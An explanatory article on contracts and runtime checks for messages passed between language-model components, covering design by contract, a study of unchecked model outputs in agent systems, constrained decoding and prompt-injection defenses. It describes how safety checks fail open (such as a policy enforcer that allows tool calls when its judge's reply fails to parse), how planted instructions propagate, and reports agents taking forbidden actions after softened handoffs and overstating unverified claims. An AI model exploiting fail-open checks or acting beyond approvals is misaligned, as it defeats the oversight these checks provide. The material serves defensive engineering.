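# Runtime-checkable contracts on messages between language model components

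## What is a contract on a message between model components?

Many AI systems are pipelines. One call to a large language model writes some text, and ordinary code passes that text to another model call or acts on it, for example by running a search or editing a file. Each step is a component, usually a single model call with its own prompt. A message is the text or data that one component passes to another or to the surrounding program. A contract states what a message must satisfy before the program sends or accepts it, and a check is the procedure that tests whether a message satisfies the contract while the system runs.

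A pipeline might be asked whether the bridge that collapsed in Genoa in 2018 was older than the Golden Gate Bridge. A decomposer writes sub-questions, and a separate answerer for each one searches documents and replies. Each answerer works in its own context, which is called factored decomposition. A writer then combines the replies. The correct answer is no, because the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937 and the Genoa bridge in 1967.

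Suppose the decomposer writes "In what year did the Golden Gate Bridge open?" An answerer needs a document to reply to that. If the decomposer instead writes "Given that the Genoa bridge opened thirty years later, which is older?", an answerer can get this right from the premise without opening a document. But the decomposer had no sources for that premise. If it had mixed up the two bridges, the answerer would probably have repeated the mistake, and the final answer would still have appeared to be based on research.

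A contract that specifies only the type of each message would accept both sub-questions. *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) defines a message as a sender, a receiver and a payload of typed objects, such as a piece of code or a review log. Its contract for a component consists of a role name, the inputs the component requires and the outputs it must produce. This is enough to catch a missing sub-question, but to catch a leaky one, the contract must also describe the sub-question's content.

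### Hoare's triple and design by contract

Software engineers had a notation for such descriptions long before language models. A Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, means that if the precondition P is true when the program C starts, then the postcondition Q is true when C finishes. C. A. R. Hoare originally wrote it as P{Q}R in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), with the braces around the program, Q, instead of the conditions.

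Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r. The precondition is "true", meaning the program requires nothing, and the postcondition is that r < y and x = r + y × q. If y is zero, the loop never ends, but the triple still holds because it only covers runs that finish. Hoare acknowledged this limit and thought it was probably better to prove such conditional correctness and have the machine give a warning when it has to abandon a run.

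Triples are useful for pipelines because they chain. Hoare's rule of composition, in the modern notation, is:

{P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q} together give {P} C₁; C₂ {Q}

In the bridge pipeline, R could be "each reply gives an opening year and the passage it came from". The answerers produce replies that satisfy R, and the writer depends on R, so an engineer can reason about one link at a time.

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, turned this logic into a practical method and built it into a programming language, Eiffel. He illustrates the method with a Paris courier. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kg, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. Each party's obligation benefits the other, and if the package weighs 9 kg, the courier has no obligation to deliver it.

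The same reasoning determines who is at fault. If a precondition fails, the bug is in the client, the code that made the call, and if a postcondition fails, it is in the supplier, the routine that did the work. Meyer adds the invariant, a property that must hold for every object of a class when it is created and after each public operation on it. In a binary tree, for example, a node's children must always have that node as their parent. According to Eiffel Software's language tutorial, a failed invariant is also the supplier's fault.

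Meyer used this allocation of blame to argue against "defensive programming", the habit of testing every condition wherever it might fail. He held that each condition is the responsibility of exactly one party, and that a routine should never re-test what its precondition assigns to the caller, because redundant tests add code and therefore bugs. He saw runtime checks mainly as a debugging aid. By default, Eiffel monitored only preconditions, partly on the grounds that a mature library can be trusted to some extent, while the new application calling it may still pass bad arguments.

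### What changes when the supplier is a model

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, replace C with a model call, C = M(π(x)), where the program fills a prompt template π with its current state x and the model M replies. When C is ordinary code, a programmer can in principle prove from its text that Q follows from P, but nobody can do this for M. They therefore argue that the postcondition of a model call "never holds by construction" and holds only where the program checks it.

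This reverses Eiffel's default. The supplier now never becomes trusted, so the postcondition check has to stay on in production. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on loops that run AI agents, goes further and says that a designer who can assume nothing about the worker must write the contract as a postcondition, judged by a party that the worker cannot reach. The judgment covers only the current run, and a sub-question that passes the check is weak evidence that the next one will.

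By the classical definition, this is arguably no longer a contract. Eiffel Software restricts contracts to relations between two software modules and excludes user input. In lecture notes, Gotshalks (2009) makes the same point with a routine whose precondition is that a person presses a numeric key, which he dismisses as wishful thinking. He places an input layer at the edge of the system to turn unreliable outside messages into reliable ones, and contracts apply only behind that layer. A model's reply is more like that keystroke than like the output of a sorting routine. Meyer also treats every violation as a bug, whereas the designer of a pipeline should expect an occasional leaky sub-question.

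The word "contract" is still defensible if the model call and its check together count as the supplier. Let C′ be the procedure "call the model, test the reply against Q, return it if it passes, otherwise stop". If the test is correct, {P} C′ {Q} is true whatever the model does, because under Hoare's proviso Q must hold only for runs that deliver a result. The composition rule also works again, but some runs produce no answer.

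When a leaky sub-question reaches an answerer, the decomposer has broken its postcondition, but an engineer cannot debug a model the way one debugs a routine. The engineer can reliably repair the program that passed the message on, so blaming that program is more useful. A check outside the model also helps when a provider retires a model and the team swaps in another. Meyer allowed a subcontractor to require less than the original contract or to deliver more, never the reverse. The check holds any replacement to delivering at least what the original contract promised.

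Outputs also vary between runs. Models normally pick each token (a word or fragment of a word) partly by chance. Hosted models' replies to identical prompts vary even at temperature zero, a setting that makes the model always take the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that this happens because the server processes many users' requests together in batches, whose size changes with the load. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computer arithmetic rounds at each step, a different order can give slightly different sums and occasionally a different token.

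*GYROval* (2026) reports that the lab got 80 different completions from 1,000 runs at temperature zero. After the lab made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the random seed does not achieve this, because a seed controls only the sampling. Even perfect repeatability would not make the postcondition hold, because a repeatable decomposer that leaks the answer to the bridge question leaks it every time.

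Several authors therefore attach a probability to the triple. Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, estimates it as the share of independent runs in which every condition passes. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, separate hard constraints, where one violation is a breach, from soft ones that allow recovery. An agent meets its contract at level (p, δ, k) if, given that the preconditions held at the start, each of these has probability at least p:

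- no hard constraint fails at any point in the session;
- whenever the share of soft constraints that hold drops below 1 − δ, it recovers to at least that level within k steps.

For the decomposer, "no answer in the sub-question" would be hard and "under twenty words" soft.

Probabilities are harder to combine across components than proofs, because multiplying them assumes that the components fail independently. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested that assumption by running 18,000 tasks through a two-agent handoff and scoring the results with code. When both agents were instances of the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where either did. If each agent fails on one task in ten, independence predicts a joint failure on 1 task in 100, but this overlap implies more than 9. A second copy of the same model is therefore a weaker safeguard than multiplication suggests. Some of the overlap could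 come from a bad handoff causing the second agent to fail. However, using a different model for one of the two agents reduced the overlap significantly, so shared blind spots probably explain part of it.

The last change is that many conditions concern meaning. Code can check whether a reply contains a four-digit year, but checking whether the cited passage supports that year requires interpreting the passage. There is also no single correct output to compare with, since "When did the Golden Gate Bridge open to traffic?" is as good as the version above. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) adapts Meyer's three terms accordingly. Preconditions become the evidence and authority that must be in place, postconditions become a class of acceptable outcomes, and invariants become prohibitions that something outside the model enforces. Song combines code assertions with rubrics that a model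 grades, and the verdict can be pass, fail or indeterminate. He also wants separate contracts for handoffs between agents, covering the payload and what happens on a timeout or failure.

### Where a constraint sits and how strongly it holds

From a study of 496 places where open-source systems call a model, Weng and colleagues derive a scheme with two dimensions, phase and strength. A constraint can sit in any of three phases:

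- Before the call, it restricts when the call happens and with which inputs. The program might refuse to call the writer until every sub-question has a reply.
- In the prompt, it shapes the request, through instructions, fixed sampling settings or a schema (a formal description of the fields, types and values a message may have).
- After the reply, it restricts what the program accepts, e.g., only replies whose quoted passage appears word for word in the document.

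The other dimension is how strongly the program enforces the constraint. A prompt-only constraint is an instruction that the program doesn't check, such as telling the decomposer not to mention dates. It fails whenever the model makes a mistake or follows conflicting instructions planted in a document. With a code-checked constraint, the program tests the value and rejects or repairs a bad one, so only a bug in the check can break the constraint. A component cannot violate a capability-bound constraint because it lacks the means to do so. For example, an answerer without a tool for sending email cannot send any, even if a document contains instructions to do so.

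For messages, the claim about code checks applies only to conditions that code can decide. If the condition concerns meaning, the checker may be a model, which can be wrong without containing any bug. The program also cannot remove some of a model's capabilities. For example, taking away the decomposer's search tool does not stop it from leaking the opening years, because the model very likely learned them in training.

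### The contracts of the bridge pipeline

| Message | Must | Must not | What code alone can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question (program to decomposer) | Carry the user's wording unchanged | Be empty | All of it |
| Sub-question (decomposer to answerer) | Ask for one fact about one named bridge | State or presuppose an opening year, an age or which bridge is older | It is a single sentence, ends in a question mark and has no digits |
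| Reply (answerer to writer) | Give one year and the passage it comes from, or "not found" | Give a year that the passage does not support, or compare the bridges | The year appears in the passage, and the passage appears in the document |
| Final answer (writer to program) | Say yes or no and give both years | Make a claim that no reply supports | Both years match the replies, and the yes or no fits them |

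One invariant applies to all four messages: "the Genoa bridge" always means the one that collapsed in 2018.

The table includes "not found" because Song insists on distinguishing missing evidence from a verified negative. A failed search gives the answerer no information about when the bridge opened, and the answerer needs to report that to the writer.

The last column falls well short of the two before it. The leaky sub-question passes every test in its row because "thirty years later" contains no digits. The invariant is just as easy to break unnoticed. Genoa opened a replacement bridge in 2020, and an answerer could return that year with a real passage from a real document and pass every code test. The final "no" would still be correct, so checking only that verdict would also miss the error.

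## What do working systems check today, and how much do they miss?

Working systems check most of their model calls, but they test the form of a reply far more than its content. The best evidence is a study by Weng and colleagues of 496 call sites, the places where a program calls a model and acts on the reply. The sites come from 40 popular agent systems totaling 13.4 million lines of code, including the coding agents Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands.

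### Measuring checks that do not exist

Anyone can list a program's checks by reading it, but a missing check leaves no trace in the code. Weng and colleagues therefore needed a separate statement of what each call site should check. They built a pipeline of four AI agents, each with its own context:

- A specification agent reads the code around the call and describes the job: its inputs, what it must achieve and how the program uses the result. Every statement has to stay true if someone replaces the current prompt, schema and parser.
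- A derivation agent sees only that description and writes the expected contract. It may include a constraint only if it can describe a failure that would happen without it, if the constraint rejects no legitimate reply, and if the other constraints don't already imply it.
- An extraction agent sees only the code and lists the constraints that the code enforces.
- A comparison agent gets the description and both contracts. It labels each expected constraint as satisfied, partial (the code covers only some values or paths), misplaced (the code enforces it too late or too weakly), missing, or conflicting (the code permits what the constraint forbids). Every label except "satisfied" counts as a gap.

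The description of the decomposer in the bridge pipeline might be "split the question into sub-questions that require research". The derivation agent could infer "must not presuppose an opening year" from this description, even if the developers had never thought about leaks.

Three of the study's authors reviewed the agents' work and made 17,428 judgments. Two labelled each item independently, and the third settled disagreements. Those who reviewed the expected contracts could not see the code either. The two reviewers' agreement was between 0.91 and 0.99 at every step on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Cohen's κ, an older measure, was only 0.60 for the expected contracts and 0.33 for whether the descriptions were independent of the implementation. κ can be low when nearly all labels are the same, and here the reviewers accepted most of what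 the agents wrote. That is a fair reason to prefer AC1, but the low κ values also mean that the reviewers agreed less on which few items were wrong.

The expected contract is a reconstruction, and another analyst would have written a somewhat different one. If details of the code had leaked into the descriptions, the expected contracts would be too lenient. The reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for such leaks, and dropping them changes the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point. The derivation agent may also have made the contracts too strict, which is harder to rule out. The admission rules and the blind review limit that risk, but the reviewers were also the study's authors.

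### What programs check

The 496 call sites produce 917 outputs, because one reply can carry several, such as a choice of tool and a note for the next call. Of these outputs, 71% go only to the program and other models. Nearly half (48%) decide which operations run next or run as code themselves, and 73% of those never reach a person. In STORM, a system that researches and writes Wikipedia-like articles, outputs pass through chains of up to 12 steps, so an instruction planted early can shape a decision several calls later without anyone seeing it.

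The programs contain 5,017 constraints and enforce 78% of them, either with code or by withholding a capability from the model. Of the constraints in prompts, 67% are requests that the program never verifies. Code could not verify some of these, such as an instruction to reason carefully. But 268 of the constraints that programs leave to the prompt concern syntax, which code can always check. For example, TradingAgents, a financial trading system, prompts its market analyst for at most eight indicators with exact names, but its code checks only whether the reply contains a tool call.

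Much of the code that handles replies is there to keep the pipeline running. Weng and colleagues counted 557 constraints that extract or tidy the usable part of a reply and 479 that handle errors or retry. Only 114 test whether a value is in an allowed set or range. Developers don't seem to add more protection where the stakes are higher. In 18 of the 23 systems that allowed a comparison, the call sites that steer the program had no stronger protection than the others.

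### What the checks miss

Of the 2,699 expected constraints, 63% are unmet. The most common reason is partial coverage, where a check handles some cases but not others (39% of all expected constraints). Another 15% are missing, 5% are conflicting and 4% are misplaced. Every system has gaps, at rates from 33% to 85%.

Programs use code to enforce 97% of the postconditions that developers wrote. This share is high almost by definition, because once a reply has arrived, a program has few ways to enforce anything except code. Postconditions also have the highest gap rate, 72%, compared with 62% for preconditions and 47% for prompt constraints. Both figures can be high because the gap rate is a share of the postconditions that the job requires, not of those that developers wrote. A program that parses a reply, strips its formatting and confirms that a field contains text has three code-checked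 postconditions, but possibly none about whether the content is acceptable. The agent Goose, for instance, accepts the names of tools that it never offered to the model.

Code checks run both before and after the call at 82% of call sites, but only 5.3% of sites satisfy their whole expected contract. This is a strict measure because missing one constraint is enough to fail. If a site needed four constraints and had an independent 37% chance of meeting each, it would meet all four only about 2% of the time. The median site satisfies a third of its contract, which better reflects normal practice.

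All 40 systems are open source, and Weng and colleagues examined one version of each. Companies with closed products may check more, because their customers hold them responsible for failures, but this study doesn't show whether they do.

Ten patterns account for 99% of the gaps, and about half of the gaps arise after the call. In one pattern, the program runs a check but treats a broken or unreadable verdict as approval.

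### Checks that fail open

When a check breaks or gives no verdict, it fails open if the program lets the message through and fails closed if the program blocks it. MITRE, a US non-profit, lists failing open as *CWE-636* in its public catalogue of software weaknesses. According to the entry, products usually fail open because their developers want them to "fail functional", which keeps them running and reduces support costs. The result is at least a false sense of security. In one of the entry's examples, a network switch starts broadcasting all traffic when its address table overflows, so an eavesdropper also receives it.

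Weng and colleagues found 146 gaps of this type in 30 of the 40 systems. The mistake can be small, as in their example from STORM, which uses a model to decide whether a user's topic is appropriate. The prompt requires "Yes." or "No." with a reason, but the code tests only whether the reply starts with "No". Any other reply approves the topic, including a lowercase "no" or a refusal to engage with it. Refusals are presumably most common for the worst topics. If the code instead required the reply to be exactly "Yes.", the check would fail closed, but it would also reject some harmless topics when the model adds a stray word.

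Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has an optional policy enforcer. Before a tool call runs, a model judges whether the call complies with a security policy and should answer "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". Five of the six return paths in the code allow the call. The enforcer returns "allow" if the request to the model fails, the reply is empty or the code cannot parse the reply, so it can deny a call only when the reply parses. Two later guards would block the call if the check crashed, but the enforcer has already turned the crash into an ordinary "allow", so neither guard ever acts.

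OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide to its toolkit for building agents, recommends failing closed for high-risk cybersecurity actions if a review times out or becomes unavailable. A pipeline that fails closed will sometimes stop unnecessarily, and developers then have to decide what happens next.

### From gaps to harm

Most gaps have no security consequences. Weng and colleagues traced all 1,697 by hand:

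- They excluded 1,407. Of these, 716 arise before a reply exists and change nothing that the program later does with it. In 303 cases, other checks stop the bad value, and in 132 the worst outcome is a failed run or lower quality. Most of the rest involve unused values, dead code or features that are off by default.
- The remaining 290 leave an open path from a bad reply to code that acts on it. For 114 of them, enforcing the missing constraint would break or narrow that path. The other 176 concern a property that plays no part in the attack, such as whether the reply is non-empty.
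- The 114 gaps come from 60 underlying mechanisms, because one fix often closes several gaps. On the standard severity scale, 9 of the mechanisms are critical and 21 high.
- In tests, 38 of the 60 mechanisms triggered.

| Pattern | What the program does | Gaps | On a path to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked call inputs | Calls the model without checking the inputs | 330 | 3 |
| Over-broad authority | Gives the model more tools than the job needs | 90 | 10 |
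| Underspecified prompt | Leaves part of the task unstated | 242 | 8 |
| Faulty request assembly | Alters the input or fails to mark it off | 93 | 12 |
| Partial format check | Checks only part of the format | 249 | 11 |
| Unchecked content | Accepts the content as it is | 253 | 20 |
| Fail-open handling | Substitutes a default for an invalid reply | 146 | 1 |
| Unvalidated action | Runs an action without checking that it was on offer | 138 | 23 |
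| Prompt-only check | Gives an instruction where code should check | 43 | 2 |
| Path-dependent check | Checks on the main path only | 101 | 23 |

Only one of the 146 fail-open gaps is in the last column, which is surprising given how serious the Gemini CLI example looks. One likely reason is that an attacker who can steer a model's reply can change it to "allow" and doesn't need to break the check. The screening also excluded gaps that need a non-default configuration, which probably removed Gemini CLI's optional enforcer. The low count therefore doesn't make the enforcer any safer for users who have switched it on.

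"Harm" here means a security failure, such as an unauthorized action, injected content or loss of service. A leaky sub-question just makes the final answer less reliable, so under this screening it would count among the 132 gaps that only affect quality or cause a failed run. For a pipeline whose whole purpose is a correct answer, 114 therefore probably undercounts the gaps that matter.

Weng and colleagues tested 58 of the mechanisms on a single model, deepseek-v4-flash, with up to ten phrasings of each bad input, and 36 triggered. Two more needed no model call. These tests show that a mechanism can trigger, but not how often it would with the model that each system normally uses. In 15 of the 22 cases that didn't trigger, the model refused to produce the bad value or the provider's safety filter blocked it, so those mechanisms might still trigger with a different model.

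Some failures happen without an attacker. JARVIS, a system that assigns tasks to other AI models, picked a tool outside its list of candidates in all five runs, because the model invented identifiers that happened to exist in the full catalogue. The coding agent Codewhale treats a reply as code if it contains a certain marker. In one test, the model mentioned the marker while explaining why it was refusing a request, and Codewhale ran two fragments of that explanation as code.

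The researchers then wrote the smallest patch they could for each of the 38 triggered mechanisms, between 1 and 366 lines long. The patches stopped all 38 original exploits. The researchers also tried one variant per patch, and the patches stopped 35 of these. They closed 23 mechanisms completely. The other 15 stayed partly open, some because the decision depends on meaning, which pattern matching cannot detect, and others because they need a stronger sandbox or new infrastructure. Labeling untrusted text in the prompt was less dependable. The researchers tried it on three mechanisms. It worked on one and failed on another, and the third had shown no effect even before the label was added. One variant per patch is a light test, since a persistent attacker would try many more. Still, most of these holes evidently took little work to narrow once someone had written down the missing constraint.

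### Failures at handoffs

A message can pass every local check at its call site and still mislead the next component. Common tools do little by default to prevent this. In OpenAI's toolkit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. If an engineer built the bridge pipeline as one such chain, these guardrails would cover the user's question and the final answer but none of the sub-questions or replies.

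Nobody seems to know how often handoffs fail in everyday use, because published studies mostly count errors in failed or staged runs. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) attributed about a third of the failures it catalogued across seven frameworks to misalignment between agents, and somewhat under a quarter to weak verification. The systems it studied ran on models that are now old. *AgentAsk* (2025) sorts 824 annotated handoff errors into corrupted intermediate results (36.8%), missing content (29.1%), ambiguous references (27.3%) and tasks sent to an unsuitable agent (6.8%). Confusing Genoa's collapsed bridge with its replacement would count as an ambiguous reference.

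Newer models still do not check each other's claims unprompted. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organizations, using models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and found no case of an agent going back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. One lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" after reading only what a peer had quoted. Verification happened only where the protocol enforced it. Automated tagging could have missed exceptions, and the paper makes no claims about failure rates, but the absence of any such case in so many runs is hard to dismiss.

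Mistakes are also common in runs that succeed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 failed debates between models with 500 successful ones and found at least one error in 91.2% of the successes. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but agents kept a wrong framing of the problem in 60% of the failures and only 8% of the successes. Part of this contrast is nearly circular, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has by definition not recovered. Still, it suggests that checking between rounds could help more than trying to prevent every first mistake. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, while giving agents access to retrieved documents cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

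Final answers are weak evidence of how agents handled errors along the way. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into six kinds of multi-agent workflow and found that quite different patterns of adopting, revising and rejecting false statements can produce the same score.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a handoff can keep a statement but remove its force. In the experiments, a reviewer model identifies a blocker, such as a missing security approval for sharing a document. A model then writes a handoff note, and an executor that sees only the note chooses an action. The reviewer found the blocker in all 1,296 runs. When the note carried the blocker over directly, the executor never took the forbidden action. After several simulated rounds of compression, 97.2% of notes no longer made the action conditional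 on approval, and the executor took the forbidden action in 31.9% of runs. Notes that deferred responsibility for the approval lost the condition less often (76.7%) but led to the forbidden action more often (60.8%).

These percentages don't estimate rates in ordinary use, because the tasks were synthetic, the researchers chose how the notes were rewritten, and the executor was instructed not to stop for mere caveats. The repair experiment is more useful to a designer. Sun and colleagues restored four fields in 64 notes, most of them damaged: that work must stop, which condition is unmet, who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. It was 7.0% when only the stop field was left out, and leaving out any one of the others had no such effect. A prompt that told the executor to check for authorization cut the rate to 1.6%, but the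 notes stayed as damaged as before, so any other component that relied on them would still be at risk. Ordinary code can require all four fields and copy them directly from the reviewer's message so that no model can soften them.

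## What can be guaranteed without reading the meaning of a message?

Without interpreting the text, ordinary code can control a message's form, how much information it can carry, and where its contents may come from and go. These guarantees hold whatever the model writes, provided the enforcing code is correct. A message can satisfy all of them and still be false, for example by giving the wrong opening year.

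### A schema for the answerer's reply

JSON is a text format that stores data in named fields. JSON Schema is a standard language for describing which fields a piece of JSON must have and which values they may take. In the bridge pipeline, an answerer must return a year and the passage it comes from, or "not found". This schema describes that reply:

```json
{
  "anyOf": [
    {
      "type": "object",
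      "properties": {
        "status": { "const": "found" },
        "passage": { "type": "string", "minLength": 1, "maxLength": 400 },
        "opening_year": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 2100 }
      },
      "required": ["status", "passage", "opening_year"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    },
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "status": { "const": "not_found" } },
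      "required": ["status"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  ]
}
```

The reply must match one of the two forms under `anyOf`. Setting `additionalProperties` to false forbids unlisted fields, so the answerer has no separate field for comparing the bridges. It also cannot report "not found" and give a year in the same reply. It could still write a comparison in the passage field, which accepts any text of up to 400 characters. Separate code has to check that the passage appears in the document and that the year appears in the passage.

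A program can enforce the schema after generation or during it. With validation after generation, a validator accepts or rejects the finished text. This works with any model, but every rejected reply wastes a call. With constrained decoding, the software that runs the model prevents invalid replies by blocking every token that would break the schema. A reply can still be invalid if it reaches its length limit before the closing brace, so there is reason to validate even then.

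The "not found" form is especially important under constrained decoding. Without it, every legal reply would contain a year, so an answerer that found nothing would have to make one up.

### Constrained decoding, step by step

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the loop that most tools share:

1. The engine updates its position in the grammar that it derived from the schema. After `"opening_year": 19`, for example, it is inside an integer.
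2. It works out which tokens can come next. Another digit is legal here and so is the closing brace, but a letter is not. After `1967`, a further digit would exceed 2100, so the number has to end.
3. The model computes a probability for every token, and the engine sets the illegal ones to zero.
4. The engine renormalizes, meaning it divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1, and samples a token.
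5. It appends the token and repeats until the model ends a complete reply.

The second step is difficult because a JSON grammar is defined over units such as a quotation mark or a whole number, whereas a model's token may contain several of these units or only part of one. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls this mismatch the main source of complexity in constrained decoding engines.

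Suppose a component must reply "yes" or "no", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, "no" 0.1 and "It" 0.7. Blocking "It" leaves a total of 0.3. "Yes" therefore gets 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 and "no" gets 0.1/0.3 = 0.33.

This can differ from the model's own preference among valid replies. *AdapTrack* (2025) defines the ideal as sampling each complete valid string in proportion to its probability under the model:

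P(s | valid) ∝ P(s) for every valid string s

Suppose the model starts its reply with "yes" 20% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. It stops right after "yes" only 10% of the time, because it usually goes on to qualify the answer, but it stops right after "no" 90% of the time. The complete reply "yes" then has probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and "no" has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so "no" should make up 82% of valid replies. Token masking instead produces "yes" 67% of the time, because it chooses the first token without considering how likely a valid ending is, and then forces the ending.

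The distortion can be larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) considers a model that assigns equal probability to every five-digit binary string and a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Each of the 17 valid strings should have probability 1/17, but masking produces 00000 half the time. According to *GrammarRL* (2026), computing the ideal distribution exactly is generally impractical because it requires the total probability of all valid continuations. But if only two replies are valid, a program can compute the full probability of each.

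Exact sampling doesn't recover the 0.7 probability the model gave to "It". Both methods discard it because no valid reply starts with that word, even if the model was about to write "It was not" and so mostly favored "no". A better remedy is to let the model reason in free text before the constraint applies.

### How reliably engines enforce schemas

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real-world schemas and tested six constrained-decoding engines on most of them. They counted a schema as covered if the engine accepted it and the model's output then satisfied it.

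| Engine | Function-call schemas | Medium GitHub schemas | Hard GitHub schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 90% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 69% | 41% |
| Llamacpp | 95% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI's built-in mode | 89% | 12% | 9% |

The open-source engines ran with a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, so the first row understates what current models can do unaided, and OpenAI's row isn't directly comparable. OpenAI's coverage is low mostly because it rejects schemas up front. When it accepted a schema, the output complied at least 92% of the time in these three groups. Rejecting a schema up front is a fairly safe way to fail, because the developer learns about the problem before any message is sent.

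An engine that silently ignores part of a schema is more dangerous than one that refuses to compile it. On the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features, XGrammar let through invalid data in 38 categories and Guidance in one. XGrammar refused to compile schemas in only 3 categories, compared with 25 for Guidance, but it appeared to support more features partly because it accepted schemas without fully enforcing them. These versions are nearly two years old, but designers should still have a separate validator check the finished message.

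Constrained decoding can be faster than unconstrained decoding. On function-call schemas, Guidance took a median of 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 for the unconstrained model, because it skips some generation steps. Llamacpp and Outlines took about 30 milliseconds per token, and Outlines also took several seconds to compile each schema.

Large schemas were still a problem in early 2026. *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests data extraction from long documents, found that the structured modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each supported only a subset of JSON Schema. On a 369-field schema for company filings, none of the output was valid. Accuracy sometimes fell even when a mode accepted the schema and returned valid JSON. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) therefore scores both whether the output fits the schema and whether each value is correct. The bridge pipeline's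 schema has only three fields, so these modes should handle it easily.

### Does a required format make answers worse?

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), which found that format restrictions harm reasoning. In one comparison, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0 when asked for JSON without a schema and 23.4 when the prompt specified one. Gemini 1.5 Flash barely changed, from 89.7 to 89.2. Geng and colleagues found the opposite on three reasoning tasks. With Guidance, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved by about three to four percentage points on each, including from 80.1% to 83.8% on school mathematics.

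These results are easier to reconcile if we separate asking for a format from enforcing it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave models the same prompt with and without constrained decoding. Across six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. In 36 of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, the effect appeared before any enforcement. The collapse of Claude 3 Haiku also followed a change in the prompt. Geng and colleagues probably missed most of this loss because their baseline model seems to have received the same request for JSON.

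In the test by Lee and colleagues, the scores of three newer closed models barely fell when the models were asked for a format, and some rose. One of the three, GPT-5.4 nano, did badly when the decoder enforced formats other than JSON, losing 59 points on mathematics in XML. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) argues that the harm depends on the model's ability, and cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Since even small closed models handled JSON well, the stronger models available now probably do too. Loss of accuracy from formatting remains a concern for pipelines that use small open models to save money.

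Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model reason before it formats its answer. A program can do this by making a second call that reformats a free-text answer, or by using a model that thinks before it replies. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does it in one generation. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and the schema applies only from then on.

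The order and names of fields matter for a similar reason. A model writes from left to right, so the schema above puts the passage before the year to let the answerer use the evidence when it generates the year. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) treats field names as instructions. The name "opening_year" is a small reminder not to report the year construction began.

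### How much a message can carry

A schema also limits how much information a message can carry. If a field has N possible values, it can convey at most log₂ N bits:

- A field with four values holds at most 2 bits.
- A year from 0 to 2100 has 2,101 possible values and holds about 11 bits.
- Fifty free tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 hold 50 × log₂ 100,000, or about 830 bits.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses this calculation to bound what a manipulated model can leak. Ordinary code sits between the model and the outside world and replaces any value not on the permitted list with a denial. The bound is per message, so ten messages can carry ten times as much. If the model chooses how many messages to send, or when, those choices carry further information.

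The passage field accounts for most of the bits in the answerer's reply. Its 400 characters are roughly 100 tokens, or about 1,660 bits. The answerer could instead return a document number and a sentence number, and the program could copy the sentence from the document. With 20 documents of 500 sentences each, the reference takes about 13 bits, and the whole reply about 24. This also stops the answerer from inventing a quotation. But if the program then shows the copied sentence to the writer, anything an attacker planted in that sentence reaches the writer too.

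In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or other document so that a model reading it will follow it. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) uses restricted types as a defense. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted text, and a privileged agent chooses the actions. The quarantined agent may pass only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list to the privileged agent as readable data. For a shopping agent, the quarantined agent reduces each product review to two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The pair has 121 possible values, just under 7 bits, and none of them contains an instruction.

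In Jacob and colleagues' three case studies, the success rate of injections fell to zero. The defense does not stop lies, so a fake review can still earn a 10, but the agent uses the median score, which limits the effect of any single review. They also limit the length of lists, because a long enough list of numbers can encode text. An integer field without a maximum can do the same, so it should also be bounded.

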